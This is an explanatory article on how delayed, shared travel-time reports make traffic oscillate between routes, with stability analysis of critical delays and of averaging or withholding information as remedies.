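# Averaging or withholding route information to prevent traffic oscillations in selfish routing

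## Selfish routing and the problem of shared, outdated information

Drivers who can choose between two roads often look up which one is faster. When many of them use the same outdated report, traffic can swing back and forth between the roads, and in bad cases the swings grow until both roads jam. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, studied this effect in a mathematical model and proposed damping the swings by either reporting travel times averaged over a past period instead of the latest measurement, or giving the report to only some of the drivers. Both methods, counterintuitively, give drivers less information than a navigation service could supply, and whether they help depends on how old the report is and what other problems affect the traffic.

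Suppose two identical roads lead from a suburb to a city. Every half hour 1,000 drivers set out, and the trip on either road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers in the group who choose it. If the group splits evenly, everyone drives for 15 minutes. If one group happens to split 520 to 480, the trips take 15.2 and 14.8 minutes. The next group sees those times before leaving, and all 1,000 drivers take the road with the lower one. Their trip takes 20 minutes, while the empty road would have taken 10. The group after that sees 20 and 10 minutes, and everyone takes the road that was empty. From then on the groups alternate between the roads, and each drives for 20 minutes instead of 15, although the times were correct when measured and every driver sensibly chose the road reported as faster.

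### Two ways to lose five minutes

The drivers in the example practise selfish routing, meaning that each picks the fastest route for themselves and ignores the delay this causes others. A Wardrop equilibrium is a division of traffic in which no driver could save time by switching route, which here means 500 drivers on each road. The social optimum is the division with the lowest average travel time. Because the two roads are identical, it is also 500 drivers on each. The price of anarchy is the average travel time at equilibrium divided by the average at the social optimum, so here it is 1. The drivers lose five minutes because traffic does not stay at the equilibrium, not because of selfishness itself.

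The economist Arthur Pigou described a different pair of roads in 1920. In a version of his example with new numbers, one road is wide and always takes 20 minutes. The other is narrow and takes 20 minutes if everybody uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Since the narrow road is never slower, all selfish drivers take it, and each drives for 20 minutes. If half of them used the wide road, they would still need 20 minutes, but the other half would need only 10, for an average of 15. The price of anarchy is 20/15, or 4/3. The loss is again five minutes, but traffic doesn't swing between the roads. Outdated reports do no harm here either, because every report, whatever its age, shows the narrow road to be at least as fast.

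An equilibrium can therefore be efficient without being stable, or the reverse, and the price of anarchy measures only inefficiency. Kaysi (1992), in *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, follows a common usage and calls the equilibrium stable because no driver gains by leaving it. In the sense that matters for oscillation, stability depends on how traffic responds to a disturbance. If 20 drivers stray to the wrong road, the equilibrium is stable when later choices shrink that imbalance and unstable when they enlarge it. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, note that classical routing games locate the equilibrium but don't explain how traffic gets there. *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*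 (2026) proves that traffic may never get there in a related problem, in which commuters choose when to travel instead of which way. Exactly one equilibrium exists in that problem, but under a wide family of plausible day-to-day adjustments the delays fail to settle at it, even if they start arbitrarily close.

The example exaggerates in one respect, since few people change roads to save 24 seconds. Logit choice is a rule by which drivers choose faster routes more often, but not always. For two roads with reported travel times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the share of drivers who take road 1 is

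$$\frac{e^{-\beta t_1}}{e^{-\beta t_1}+e^{-\beta t_2}}$$

where β sets their sensitivity. At β = 0 they ignore the report and split evenly; at very large β they all take the road with the lower figure. Krall and colleagues use this rule in their model and cite empirical work that supports it. Its effect on the example is large. With β = 0.1 per minute, the report of 15.2 against 14.8 minutes sends 510 drivers to the faster road, the next report sends 505 to the other, and the imbalance dies away. With β = 1 per minute the numbers are 599 and then 878, and the swing builds up. Both runs use a report of the same age, so age alone does not decide the outcome.

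### Where the delay comes from

Information delay, written τ, is the time between the traffic state a report describes and the moment drivers act on it. Part of this delay comes from measurement, because the travel time on a stretch of road is unknown until a vehicle has driven it and the data have reached the service that compiles the report. The Eastern Transportation Coalition (2024), a partnership of 19 US states and the District of Columbia, measured this lag on a freeway near Atlanta by comparing commercial traffic feeds with Bluetooth detectors along the road. At the onset of congestion, the two feeds that verifiably arrived in real time were late by 1.1 and 2.4 minutes on average. Averages in the Coalition's earlier programme ranged from 3.4 to 7.1 minutes. The Coalition dated each detector reading by the end of the trip, so these figures exclude the time the measured driver had already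 spent in the queue. The Atlanta freeway also carries about 128,000 vehicles a day, and the lag can be much longer where few cars send data. In a Berlin trial around 1990, Kaysi reports, only some 700 cars carried the equipment, and many streets went without a measurement for whole intervals.

The time between updates adds to the delay, because each figure keeps ageing until the next one replaces it. The operators of a Tokyo pilot in the late 1970s refreshed their guidance every 15 minutes, and those in Berlin did so every 5. The Coalition asked its suppliers for new data every minute.

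Faster sensors and updates don't remove the delay caused by the drive itself. Someone who leaves home for a bridge 20 minutes away reaches its traffic 20 minutes after choosing it, and Krall and colleagues count this time as part of the information delay, τ. In their simulations of a street grid, drivers commit to a whole route at the start, which creates this kind of delay even when the report is current. A feed that lags by one minute can still leave a commuter with an information delay of 20 minutes, unless the commuter can change route on the way.

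Traffic reports can be poor for reasons other than delay. *Network Efficiency and Drivers' Behaviour in an ATIS Environment* (Emmerink, Verhoef and Nijkamp, 1995) lists measurement error and the format in which drivers receive the information, along with slow transmission and periodic updating. Errors and confusing displays make a report worse without making it older, and they don't necessarily cause traffic to oscillate between routes.

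### Overreaction and its neighbours

Overreaction causes the swing, because so many drivers respond to the same report that the road reported as faster becomes the slower one. Krall and colleagues take the term from Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi (1991), who argued in *Dynamic network models and driver information systems* that better information for motorists could be counterproductive as well as beneficial. Kaysi, whose thesis Ben-Akiva supervised, describes three counterproductive effects and calls them oversaturation, overreaction and concentration.

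Kaysi's evidence for overreaction is suggestive but rather thin, and it includes no measurements of traffic swinging between two real roads. Listeners overreacted to a French radio service that advised holidaymakers on routes and departure days. In a 1979 simulation, Kobayashi found that traffic oscillated once 90% of drivers followed shortest-route guidance. Fujii warned in 1986 that guiding most vehicles this way might make traffic swing between alternative routes.

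Oversaturation occurs when a driver receives more information than he or she can process, and chooses badly or stops watching the road. It could happen even if only one car in the city had a navigation device. Overreaction requires many drivers, and it can occur even when all of them understand the report perfectly.

Concentration is harder to tell apart from overreaction, because both put too many drivers on one road. Drivers who know little about traffic spread out because they disagree about which road is better. Accurate information makes their beliefs more alike, so those with similar preferences take the same road at the same time. Pigou's roads show how this can lengthen trips. If half of the drivers wrongly believe that the narrow road is always jammed and take the wide one, the average trip lasts 15 minutes. Once they learn of their mistake, everybody takes the narrow road, and the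 average rises to 20 minutes and stays there.

Kaysi distinguishes overreaction from concentration by whether a perfect forecast would remove the problem. Overreaction keeps traffic away from equilibrium because neither the drivers nor the information service foresee how everyone else will use the report, so a forecast that correctly predicted this response would remove it. Concentration can occur even when drivers are perfectly rational and know exactly what awaits them, because information can lead traffic to an inefficient equilibrium. In Pigou's case, drivers have no better choice because they are already at the Wardrop equilibrium. Emmerink and colleagues similarly argue that information may guide traffic to the equilibrium, which on congested roads is not the social optimum.

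### The doubts of 1991

Around 1990 most developers of route guidance expected it to save time. Kaysi cites savings of 9 to 14% for equipped drivers in the Tokyo pilot, where few cars had the equipment. In a simulation of London by the UK's Transport and Road Research Laboratory, total travel time fell by 2.5% when a tenth of the vehicles had guidance and by up to 6.2% when all of them did. The guided vehicles in the simulation responded to the actual conditions of the day, so outdated reports could not mislead them. The benefit of informing everyone may not hold when reports are out of date.

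Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey (1991) questioned whether such systems must reduce congestion. In their model of a morning rush hour, commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes, and the capacity of each route varies at random. Telling every driver the exact capacities lowers the expected cost of travel, but imperfect information may not, because drivers also change their departure times and can crowd the road at a worse moment. According to Kaysi's summary, earlier work by the same group found that for some parameter values even perfect information could raise drivers' average costs compared with no information.

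These results concern equilibrium. The commuters in the 1991 model do not switch back and forth between the routes, so the paper supports the view that information can do harm, but not that it does so by causing oscillation. A remedy for oscillation would not obviously help these commuters. The same caution applies to Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows every driver at equilibrium.

Other economists reached more favourable conclusions about information. Emmerink and colleagues modelled a single road on which accidents sometimes raise the cost of driving, and people could respond by staying at home or travelling some other way. With linear demand and cost curves, informing some people lowered expected travel costs and also benefited the uninformed, who met fewer cars on bad days. The model had only one road, so it could not show drivers overreacting by switching between routes.

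Later evidence has not settled the question. *Mitigating Traffic Congestion*, a comparison of 99 US urban areas between 1994 and 2014, associates the adoption of 511 traveller-information services with 175 million fewer hours of travel time a year. This is good evidence that public traffic information is not harmful overall, though city-wide figures could easily miss oscillations between two particular roads. In the laboratory, *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports that informing everyone was counterproductive at first but helpful in the long run. The effect of navigation apps was even less settled in 2018, when the journalist Alexis Madrigal wrote *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*. Alexandre Bayen, who directed transport research at the University of California, Berkeley, had simulated a freeway accident in which app users crowded the exits and side streets and made the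 jam worse, but he told Madrigal that the net effect on a whole region was an open problem.

### Averaging and withholding

The two proposals of Krall and colleagues address only overreaction. Averaging replaces the latest reading with the mean over a past period, the averaging window T, so a brief imbalance barely changes the report. Withholding lowers the informed share f, the fraction of drivers who receive and use the report. The others choose at random, so fewer drivers rush to the same route. In the model, each proposal can help when the information delay is long but does harm when the report is nearly fresh.

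The opening example shows why both have drawbacks. Once the oscillation has started, the last two groups on each road have taken 20 minutes and 10 minutes, or the reverse. A report averaged over both groups gives 15 minutes for either road, and if the next 1,000 drivers split evenly, they have a good trip. But the following report still includes a group from the old oscillation, so it gives 17.5 minutes for one road and 12.5 for the other, and everyone rushes to the road that looks faster. With a two-group average, only one group in three splits evenly. A longer averaging window weakens the effect of each swing further, but the report then takes longer to reflect a real change such as an accident.

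If only 200 of the 1,000 drivers get the plain report and the other 800 split evenly, the 200 still move together, so the roads carry 600 and 400 drivers, with trips of 16 and 14 minutes. Traffic still swings between the roads, but the average trip falls from 20 minutes to 15.2. The informed drivers fare worst because they are always on the 16-minute road. If an accident blocked one of the roads, 400 uninformed drivers would still take it.

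Averaging or withholding route information can also reduce drivers' trust in it. Emmerink and colleagues doubted that information serving the system at drivers' expense could steer them for long, since drivers who know the roads ignore advice they do not believe. An averaged travel time is not a lie, but a commuter who keeps finding it wrong may stop looking at it.

The two proposals also differ in how they affect an inefficient equilibrium. When traffic is steady, the average of the past equals the present, so averaging leaves the Wardrop equilibrium unchanged and Pigou's drivers would still lose their five minutes. Withholding can change the equilibrium, because uninformed drivers who choose at random would put some traffic on Pigou's wide road and shorten the average trip, even though there was no oscillation to damp. A shorter average trip under withholding therefore doesn't prove that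 it stopped an oscillation. Both proposals need to be judged on whether the oscillation disappears and how much travel time drivers lose as a result.

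## Why delayed information makes traffic swing between roads

In the half-hourly example, every group of drivers found the roads empty. On a real road, cars that entered ten minutes ago are often still there and slow down the cars entering now. Krall and colleagues model this continuous traffic on two identical roads. If the information delay τ is shorter than a critical delay, a small imbalance between the roads dies out. If it is longer, traffic swings from road to road, and the swings grow until both roads jam.

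### Two roads that can jam

The model tracks the load N of each road, which is the number of vehicles on it. The load changes at the rate at which vehicles enter minus the rate at which they leave:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}(N)$$

Krall and colleagues scale the units so that the drive along an empty road takes 1 unit of time, and a load of 1 stands for a fixed number of vehicles that depends on the size of the road. The travel time is then $(e^N-1)/N$, which rises from 1 on an empty road to 1.7 at a load of 1 and 3.2 at a load of 2. Dividing the load by the travel time gives the outflow:

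$$\text{outflow}(N) = \frac{N^2}{e^N-1}$$

At low loads, the outflow rises with the load because more vehicles are there to leave. It peaks at about 0.65 when the load is about 1.6. Beyond that load, the slowdown outweighs the extra vehicles and the outflow falls. Measurements on real roads show a similar rise and fall.

Suppose vehicles arrive at a total rate of 1.1 and split evenly, so that each road receives 0.55. The outflow equals 0.55 at two different loads, 0.884 and 2.554. The lower load is the equilibrium. If a few extra vehicles enter at that load, the outflow rises above the inflow until the surplus clears. At the upper load, any extra vehicle starts a jam because it reduces the outflow below 0.55, which makes the load grow and the outflow fall further. If the total inflow exceeds about 1.3, twice the peak outflow of one road, no equilibrium exists and the roads jam no matter how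 drivers split between them.

Drivers choose between the roads by the logit rule, using travel times from τ time units ago. Since the roads are identical, drivers would reach the same equilibrium by tossing a coin, so reporting travel times has no benefit here to offset its harm. Krall and colleagues chose this setting to isolate the effect of delay.

Traffic starts with one road slightly above the equilibrium load and the other slightly below it. Drivers favour the emptier road and keep favouring it after it becomes the fuller one, because the report is delayed. When the report changes, they overload the other road in the same way. If the swings grow, one road eventually passes the upper load and jams. Almost every new driver then takes the other road, which cannot discharge an inflow of 1.1 and jams as well.

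### How an imbalance grows or dies out

Let x be the imbalance, meaning the amount by which one road exceeds the equilibrium load while the other falls short of it by the same amount. The imbalance drains away even if nobody changes route, because the fuller road also has the larger outflow. The clearing rate a measures how fast this happens, and it equals the slope of the outflow curve at the equilibrium. Drivers also steer away from the road reported as slower. The response strength b is how much the inflow to a road falls for each extra unit of reported imbalance. For small imbalances, the model reduces to

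$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -a\,x(t) - b\,x(t-\tau)$$

The difference between the two loads is 2x and satisfies the same equation. The response strength b is half the product of the total inflow, the drivers' sensitivity β and the travel time that one more unit of load adds at equilibrium. The age of the report determines only which past imbalance the drivers respond to and does not affect b.

When the report is current, τ is zero and the imbalance shrinks at the rate (a + b)x, so the drivers' response speeds up the recovery. With an old report, x(t−τ) can have the opposite sign to x(t), and drivers then avoid the road that used to be fuller and add traffic to the one that is fuller now.

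If b is below a, this mistake can never make the imbalance grow for long. Suppose the imbalance is about to exceed every value it has had so far. Clearing reduces it at a rate of a times its present size. The drivers are responding to an earlier imbalance, which was no larger, so they can increase it at a rate of at most b times its present size. The imbalance therefore shrinks instead of reaching a new high. Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, proves that for this kind of equation every imbalance dies out, whatever the delay, as long as b is no larger than a, and that if b exceeds a, imbalances die out when the delay is below a single critical value and grow when it is above that value.

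To find the critical delay, consider a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, $x(t)=\cos(\omega t)$, where ω sets how quickly it repeats. Putting this into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms gives

$$\cos(\omega\tau) = -\frac{a}{b}, \qquad \sin(\omega\tau) = \frac{\omega}{b}$$

The squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1, so $\omega = \sqrt{b^2-a^2}$. The critical delay is therefore

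$$\tau_c = \frac{\arccos(-a/b)}{\sqrt{b^2-a^2}}$$

No such swing exists when b is below a, because a cosine cannot be less than −1.

Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, had already derived this formula for customers who choose between two queues. Their work was motivated by places such as hospital emergency rooms, one of which displayed a waiting time that was 20 minutes old. In one of their examples, a is 1 and b is 5, so the critical delay is about 0.36. The queues evened out at a delay of 0.34 but kept oscillating at 0.40. The swings settle at a constant size because these queues always discharge more customers as they lengthen. An unstable equilibrium therefore does not by itself produce a jam. Krall and colleagues' roads jam because their outflow falls once the load is too high.

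### The critical delay in numbers

Krall and colleagues found the boundary between stable and unstable traffic numerically. The values of a, b and the critical delay below are instead calculated here from their published model, using their setting of β = 1.

At an inflow of 1.1, the slope of the outflow curve at the equilibrium load of 0.884 is a = 0.307. One more unit of load adds 0.92 to the travel time there, so b is half of 1.1 × 1 × 0.92, or 0.506. The arccosine of −0.307/0.506 is 2.22 and the square root is 0.402, so the critical delay is 2.22/0.402, or about 5.5. The formula can be checked against one point in the paper. Krall and colleagues found that at a delay of 5, traffic becomes unstable at an inflow of about 1.115, and the formula gives a critical delay of 5.01 for that inflow.

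| Total inflow | Share of capacity | a | b | Critical delay | Period of the swing at that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73% | 0.434 | 0.379 | none | none |
| 1.02 | 79% | 0.378 | 0.432 | 12.6 | 30.0 |
| 1.10 | 85% | 0.307 | 0.506 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| 1.20 | 93% | 0.202 | 0.636 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| 1.295 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

Heavier traffic makes the roads less stable because the outflow curve flattens towards its peak, so imbalances clear more slowly, and because each extra vehicle adds more to the travel time, so drivers respond more strongly. When inflow is below about 0.99, roughly three quarters of capacity, b is smaller than a, and the equilibrium is stable even with very old reports. Reports less than about 1.6 time units old do not reduce the traffic that the roads can carry, which agrees with the simulations of Krall and colleagues at short delays.

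If an empty road takes 10 minutes to drive, the critical delay at an inflow of 1.1 is 55 minutes, far more than the lag of a modern traffic feed. But on this time scale, β = 1 means 0.1 per minute, the sensitivity at which the swing in the half-hourly example died away. If drivers are ten times as sensitive, with β = 1 per minute, b rises to 5.1 and the critical delay falls to 3.2 minutes. A commuter who chooses a route 20 minutes before reaching the bridge has a delay between these two values. Krall and colleagues chose β = 1 as an intermediate setting and did not estimate it from traffic, so their model explains how delay can destabilise two roads but does not establish that it does so on any particular pair.

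### The length of a swing

The formula also gives the period of the swing, which is the time between successive peak loads on a road. At the critical delay, the period is 2π/ω. For an inflow of 1.1, this is 15.6, which is 4.6 more than twice the delay.

When road 1 becomes the fuller road, reports still describe it as the faster one for the next τ units of time, and most drivers keep choosing it. The reports then change in favour of road 2, but road 1 still needs time to drain before the loads are equal again. Half a swing therefore lasts for the delay plus the draining time, and the other half repeats this with the roads exchanged. Krall and colleagues give the period as approximately 2τ plus a constant. In the three middle rows of the table, subtracting twice the delay from the period leaves between 4.1 and 4.8, so the remainder is roughly constant except very close to full capacity.

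### A grid of streets

A model with two identical roads leaves out most of what makes traffic information useful, such as the difference between busy and quiet streets. Krall and colleagues also simulated individual vehicles on a 5 × 5 square grid. Vehicles enter at random moments, with origins and destinations drawn at random from the whole grid. Each driver adds up the reported travel times of the streets along each of the shortest paths to the destination, then picks a path by the logit rule. The streets follow the same outflow curve as before but are larger, so each street's outflow peaks when it holds about 16 vehicles.

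Random arrivals make it harder to recognise a jam, because a street can fill up briefly and then recover. Chance fluctuations can also cause lasting congestion, even when the report is fresh. Krall and colleagues therefore classified traffic as congested only when the load passed 100 vehicles, well above the 16 at which outflow starts to fall. They ran each simulation for 400 time steps to catch jams that develop slowly, and repeated each combination of inflow and delay 100 times, starting from an empty grid. They defined the grid's capacity as the inflow at which half of the runs ended in congestion.

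This limit fell as the delay increased. Longer delays also raised the average load, especially on the central streets, which carry the most traffic under any report. When Krall and colleagues tracked the load on two alternative routes through the simulated grid at a long delay, it alternated between them, and the swings grew until both routes were overloaded. This alternation points to overreaction more clearly than a higher average load, which could have had other causes. The same grid was later used to test averaged reports and partly informed drivers.

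### Earlier simulations of individual cars

Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues (2000) found in *Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario* that route information could destabilise traffic. They simulated cars that moved in small steps along either of two equivalent routes. Davis (2009) reports in *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* that the travel times on the two routes rose and fell out of phase instead of settling at a common value. Wahle and colleagues also found that the information reduced the system's overall performance, although it should have helped to spread the traffic.

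The delay was not set separately but arose because the latest travel time came from the last car to finish the route. *Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2009) describes the arrangement and rebuilds it with a single exit. A board at the entrance shows the travel times for two routes. Informed drivers take the route with the shorter time, and the rest choose at random. In this version, each route is 2,000 cells long and a car covers at most 3 cells per step, so a posted travel time belongs to a driver who entered at least 667 steps earlier. Traffic oscillated when the board showed travel times. It also oscillated when the board showed the current average speed or a measure of how tightly the cars were bunched, although Dong and colleagues attribute part of this to queues at the shared exit.

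This kind of delay gets longer as the road fills up, because the cars that supply the data take longer to finish. Krall and colleagues keep τ fixed, so their model leaves out this further source of instability.

*Information in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, a longer study of such a two-route scenario, attributes the loss in performance to concentration. But if the routes are equivalent, the equilibrium is already efficient, so by Kaysi's distinction the loss comes from overreaction.

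Davis found similar swings with two unequal routes and a more detailed model of driving. A broken-down car blocks one lane of a two-lane freeway, and drivers can leave for a slower bypass. They compare smoothed travel times from cars that have recently finished each route. The freeway travel time rose and fell with a period of about 1,000 seconds, while the bypass travel time stayed at about 120 seconds. The freeway's period was much longer than the delay because the queue behind the broken-down car took a long time to clear. When a road has to recover from a jam, the "constant" that Krall and colleagues add to twice the delay can therefore make up most of the period.

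### How far the result carries

The critical delay applies to small disturbances. Krall and colleagues started their two-road simulations only 0.1 above and below the equilibrium loads, and the results matched the formula well. A larger disturbance can jam the roads even when their equilibrium is stable. For example, if a storm pushes the loads on both roads above 2.554 when the inflow is 1.1, each road discharges less traffic than it receives, and both stay jammed no matter how recent the report is.

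Garjani and colleagues prove a result that also covers large disturbances, for any number of parallel roads. In their model, drivers see current figures but shift between roads gradually. Traffic returns to equilibrium from a wide range of uncongested starting points if the lowest slope of the outflow curve is greater than half the product of the inflow, the drivers' sensitivity and the steepest slope of the reported figure. This is the condition "b below a", but it uses the worst values anywhere in the uncongested range instead of those at the equilibrium. Traffic that fails this condition may still be stable. Because the result assumes that reports arrive without delay, it does not show that drivers with old reports would recover from a large disturbance.

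The exact form of the logit rule matters less, because only its slope affects b near the equilibrium. *Queues with Delayed Information (2022)* extends the two-queue analysis to a more general family of choice rules and again derives a critical delay, which depends on the rule.

Drivers in the grid simulations cannot change route during the trip, so the results may exaggerate the problem for people whose phones suggest new routes as they drive. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) models apps that use current congestion data to update each driver's route at the next junction, and proves that traffic can still oscillate between two parallel highways. In its example, both highways are congested and discharge cars at a fixed maximum rate, so an extra car does not raise the outflow and the clearing rate is zero. The share of drivers taking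 each highway adjusts gradually, which has much the same effect as a delay, and the imbalance keeps swinging by the same amount forever. When both highways flow freely, the swings die out. Drivers in the example can choose a route at only one junction, so it does not show whether changing route later in the trip would calm the traffic.

Other models support the general mechanism. *Impact on Traffic of Route Recommendations* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2024) models a road network in which delayed recommendations can make traffic unstable. Current recommendations can leave traffic stable but make the network less efficient when many drivers follow them. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes swings between successive runs of a planning program, which reassigned trips in a simulated city according to the travel times from its previous run.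 These swings do not show that drivers in Dallas oscillated between roads during a day.

None of these studies measured a swing caused by delayed reports in a real city. Bianchin and Pasqualetti used data from highway sensors to illustrate their model, but they demonstrated the oscillation mathematically. Krall and colleagues left the size of the effect in real street networks to future work. Traffic detectors could measure the outflow curve, which gives the clearing rate. The critical delay is also very sensitive to the response strength, which is harder to measure because it requires knowing how many drivers change route when the reported times change.

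## Reporting travel times averaged over a period

A navigation service can choose to publish average travel times over a period instead of current ones. Averaging weakens drivers' response to a brief surge, but it also makes the information older, since the data in an average over the past hour are half an hour old on average. Whether averaging helps depends on which effect is stronger.

### Two kinds of average

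A moving average gives equal weight to every reading in the averaging window T and ignores everything earlier. Krall and colleagues took the idea from research on power grids and optical-fibre networks, where averaging prevents similar feedback. In their two-road model, they first average the load N of each road:

$$\bar N(t)=\frac{1}{T}\int_{t-\tau-T}^{t-\tau}N(s)\,ds$$

Drivers then see the travel time for this average load. The window ends τ time units ago because the newest reading is that old. For example, with an information delay of 5 and a window of 20, the report covers the period from 25 to 5 time units ago. The travel time at the average load differs slightly from the average travel time because each extra vehicle slows a busy road more than a quiet one, but the two agree for small imbalances.

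A recursive filter, also known as exponential smoothing, needs no archive of past readings. Whenever a new reading arrives, the service moves the published figure part of the way towards it:

$$\text{new figure}=\alpha\times\text{new reading}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{old figure}$$

With α = 0.1, the newest reading has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. The filter has no window, so its time constant describes its memory: the time it takes for a reading's weight to fall to 37% of its initial value. If readings arrive steadily, their average age equals the time constant in this filter and half the window in a moving average.

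### How averaging changes a swing

Suppose the imbalance between the roads swings as cos(ωt), so that it repeats every 2π/ω units of time. Its moving average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_{t-\tau-T}^{t-\tau}\cos(\omega s)\,ds=\frac{\sin(\omega T/2)}{\omega T/2}\,\cos\!\big(\omega(t-\tau-T/2)\big)$$

The swing still appears in the report, but smaller and later. The fraction on the right gives the share of the swing that remains, which is 90% when the window is a quarter of the swing's period and 64% when it is half. If the window matches the period exactly, the peaks and troughs cancel and the swing vanishes from the report. However, averaging also lengthens the delay from τ to τ + T/2, as the cosine on the right shows.

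Very short windows do more harm than good. The added delay grows in proportion to the window's length, but the swing hardly shrinks until the window covers a good part of the swing's period. The critical delay therefore falls at first, by about half the window's length.

At an inflow of 1.1, traffic at the critical delay oscillates with a period of 15.6, so averaging travel times over a window of 15.6 would hide that oscillation from drivers completely. But traffic can also oscillate more slowly, and the average would still show drivers those oscillations, so a test for stability has to cover every possible period.

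To carry out this test, let the imbalance change as $e^{\lambda t}$, where λ is a complex number. Its real part is the rate of growth, and its imaginary part is ω. As before, a is the clearing rate and b is the response strength. An imbalance of this form is possible only if

$$\lambda+a+b\,e^{-\lambda\tau}\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}=0$$

Traffic is stable when every solution has a negative real part. At the critical delay, a swing neither grows nor shrinks, so λ = iω. Writing s for the share of the swing that remains in the report, the equation then splits into two:

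$$\omega^2+a^2=b^2s^2,\qquad \tau_c=\frac{\arccos\!\big(-a/(bs)\big)}{\omega}-\frac{T}{2}$$

The first gives ω, and the second gives the critical delay. Without averaging, s is 1 and T is 0, so the formula reduces to the one for a plain report.

### Short windows hurt and long windows help

The table continues the example of two roads with an inflow of 1.1, where a = 0.307 and b = 0.506. Its figures were calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper by Krall and colleagues. The middle columns describe the swing at the critical delay.

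| Averaging window | Share of the swing left in the report | Period of the swing | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 89% | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 77% | 26.0 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 67% | 42.5 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 62% | 97.6 | 20.6 |

For a window of 5, the first equation gives ω = 0.33, and 89% of the swing remains, so drivers respond as if b were 0.451 instead of 0.506. The arccosine of −0.307/0.451 is 2.32, and dividing it by 0.33 gives a total delay of 7.0. Averaging accounts for 2.5 of this, which leaves a critical delay of 4.5. Averaging over 5 time units would thus destabilise roads that would be stable with plain reports 5 units old, if the averaged reports were equally old.

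A window of 5 is close to the worst choice. The critical delay returns to 5.5 at a window of about 11.3 and keeps rising as the window grows. Between windows of 20 and 50, each extra unit of window raises the critical delay by about 0.4.

Long windows work because they weaken fast swings so much that only slow ones can persist. An imbalance clears by itself if the drivers' weakened response, bs, is smaller than a, which happens here when less than 61% of the swing remains in the report. With a window of 50, only swings with a period of more than about 95 stay above this limit. A delay of 10 is a much smaller part of a swing that lasts 97.6 than of one that lasts 15.6.

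This is less encouraging for commuters because the windows are so long. If an empty road takes 10 minutes to drive, the break-even window is nearly two hours long, and a window of 50 lasts more than eight hours. The inflow on a real road would rarely stay constant for that long.

More sensitive drivers do not make short windows useful. For drivers ten times as sensitive, whose critical delay with a plain report is 3.2 minutes, averaging over any period between about 11 minutes and 17 hours would make traffic unstable even if the newest reading were current. The reason is that with τ = 0, a steady swing has to satisfy

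$$\frac{\sin(\omega T)}{\omega T}=-\frac{a}{b}$$

The left side never falls below −0.217, so an average of current readings can start a swing by itself only if b is more than about 4.6 times a. In the original example b is 1.6 times a, so averaging cannot start a swing by itself, whatever the window.

### The recursive filter copes better

In the same model, a recursive filter gives a higher critical delay than a moving average whose data are equally old on average. Without averaging, the critical delay is 5.5. A filter with a time constant of 2.5 raises it to 6.4, while the equivalent window of 5 lowers it to 4.5. A time constant of 25 raises it to about 40, roughly twice the value for a window of 50. The filter needs a time constant of only 1.4 to match the critical delay without averaging.

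These figures come from replacing the moving average in the equation with a filter of time constant c:

$$\lambda+a+\frac{b\,e^{-\lambda\tau}}{1+\lambda c}=0$$

The filter reduces a swing to $1/\sqrt{1+\omega^2c^2}$ of its size and delays it by $\arctan(\omega c)/\omega$. This delay is always less than $c$, whereas a moving average delays every swing by the full average age of its readings. The filter follows the swing more closely because it gives more weight to fresh readings. Its older readings, which have little weight, come from different phases of the swing and partly cancel. If the newest reading has no delay, the equation becomes a quadratic with only positive coefficients. All its solutions have negative real parts, so the filter cannot start a swing by itself, however sensitive the drivers are.

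Even so, the filter may need a very long memory. If the more sensitive drivers choose their route 20 minutes before they reach the road, the filter would need a time constant of over four hours to keep traffic stable. Krall and colleagues tested only the moving average, so their simulations on a grid of streets don't show how the filter would perform when arrivals are random.

### Fresh data and old data

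Krall and colleagues measured how averaging changes the critical inflow, the highest rate of arriving vehicles that the roads can carry without lasting congestion. They varied the length of the averaging window at three information delays. With a delay of 1, averaging always lowered the critical inflow. With a delay of 5, only long enough windows raised it. With a delay of 10, even fairly short windows raised it, and averaging almost never lowered it.

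According to the stability equation, averaging over a window of 50 lowers the critical inflow from 1.295 to about 1.24 at a delay of 1, a drop of about 4%. It raises the critical inflow from 1.115 to about 1.20 at a delay of 5, and from about 1.035 to 1.16 at a delay of 10, the latter a rise of about 12%. The window has no effect on the critical inflow at a delay of about 2.8, or 28 minutes on roads that take 10 minutes to drive when empty. No window can raise the critical inflow above 1.295, the full capacity of the two roads.

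On the 5 × 5 grid of streets, a window of 50 also reduced the share of simulations that ended in congestion when the delay was long, but increased it when the delay was short. Drivers can still see from a long average that the central streets are busier than the outer ones, because that difference lasts. But a long average largely hides a random surge on one street, so drivers whose information is otherwise fresh lose the chance to avoid it.

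### Queues with an average on display

Pender and colleagues reached a related result in a version of their two-queue model in which customers see the average queue length over a window ending at the present. Some hospitals publish waiting times averaged over the past four hours, and Disneyland's app shows averaged waits for its rides. Customers who saw the current queue lengths would always even out the queues, so any instability in the model must come from the averaging.

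*An Asymptotic Analysis of Queues with Delayed Information* (Pender, Rand and Wesson, 2018) returns to the example with a = 1 and b = 5. The queues become unstable when the averaging window exceeds 2.14, whereas the critical delay for a single reading is 0.36. The readings in a window of 2.14 are 1.07 old on average, about three times that critical delay. The queues can tolerate older readings because averaging weakens the swings in the report.

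In simulations of the same example, the queues evened out with a window of 2 but kept oscillating with a window of 4. A calculation from the model shows that they also settle with any window longer than about 5.96, which is a second solution to the two equations that define the critical window. As with the roads, a medium window can be worse than a very short or very long one.

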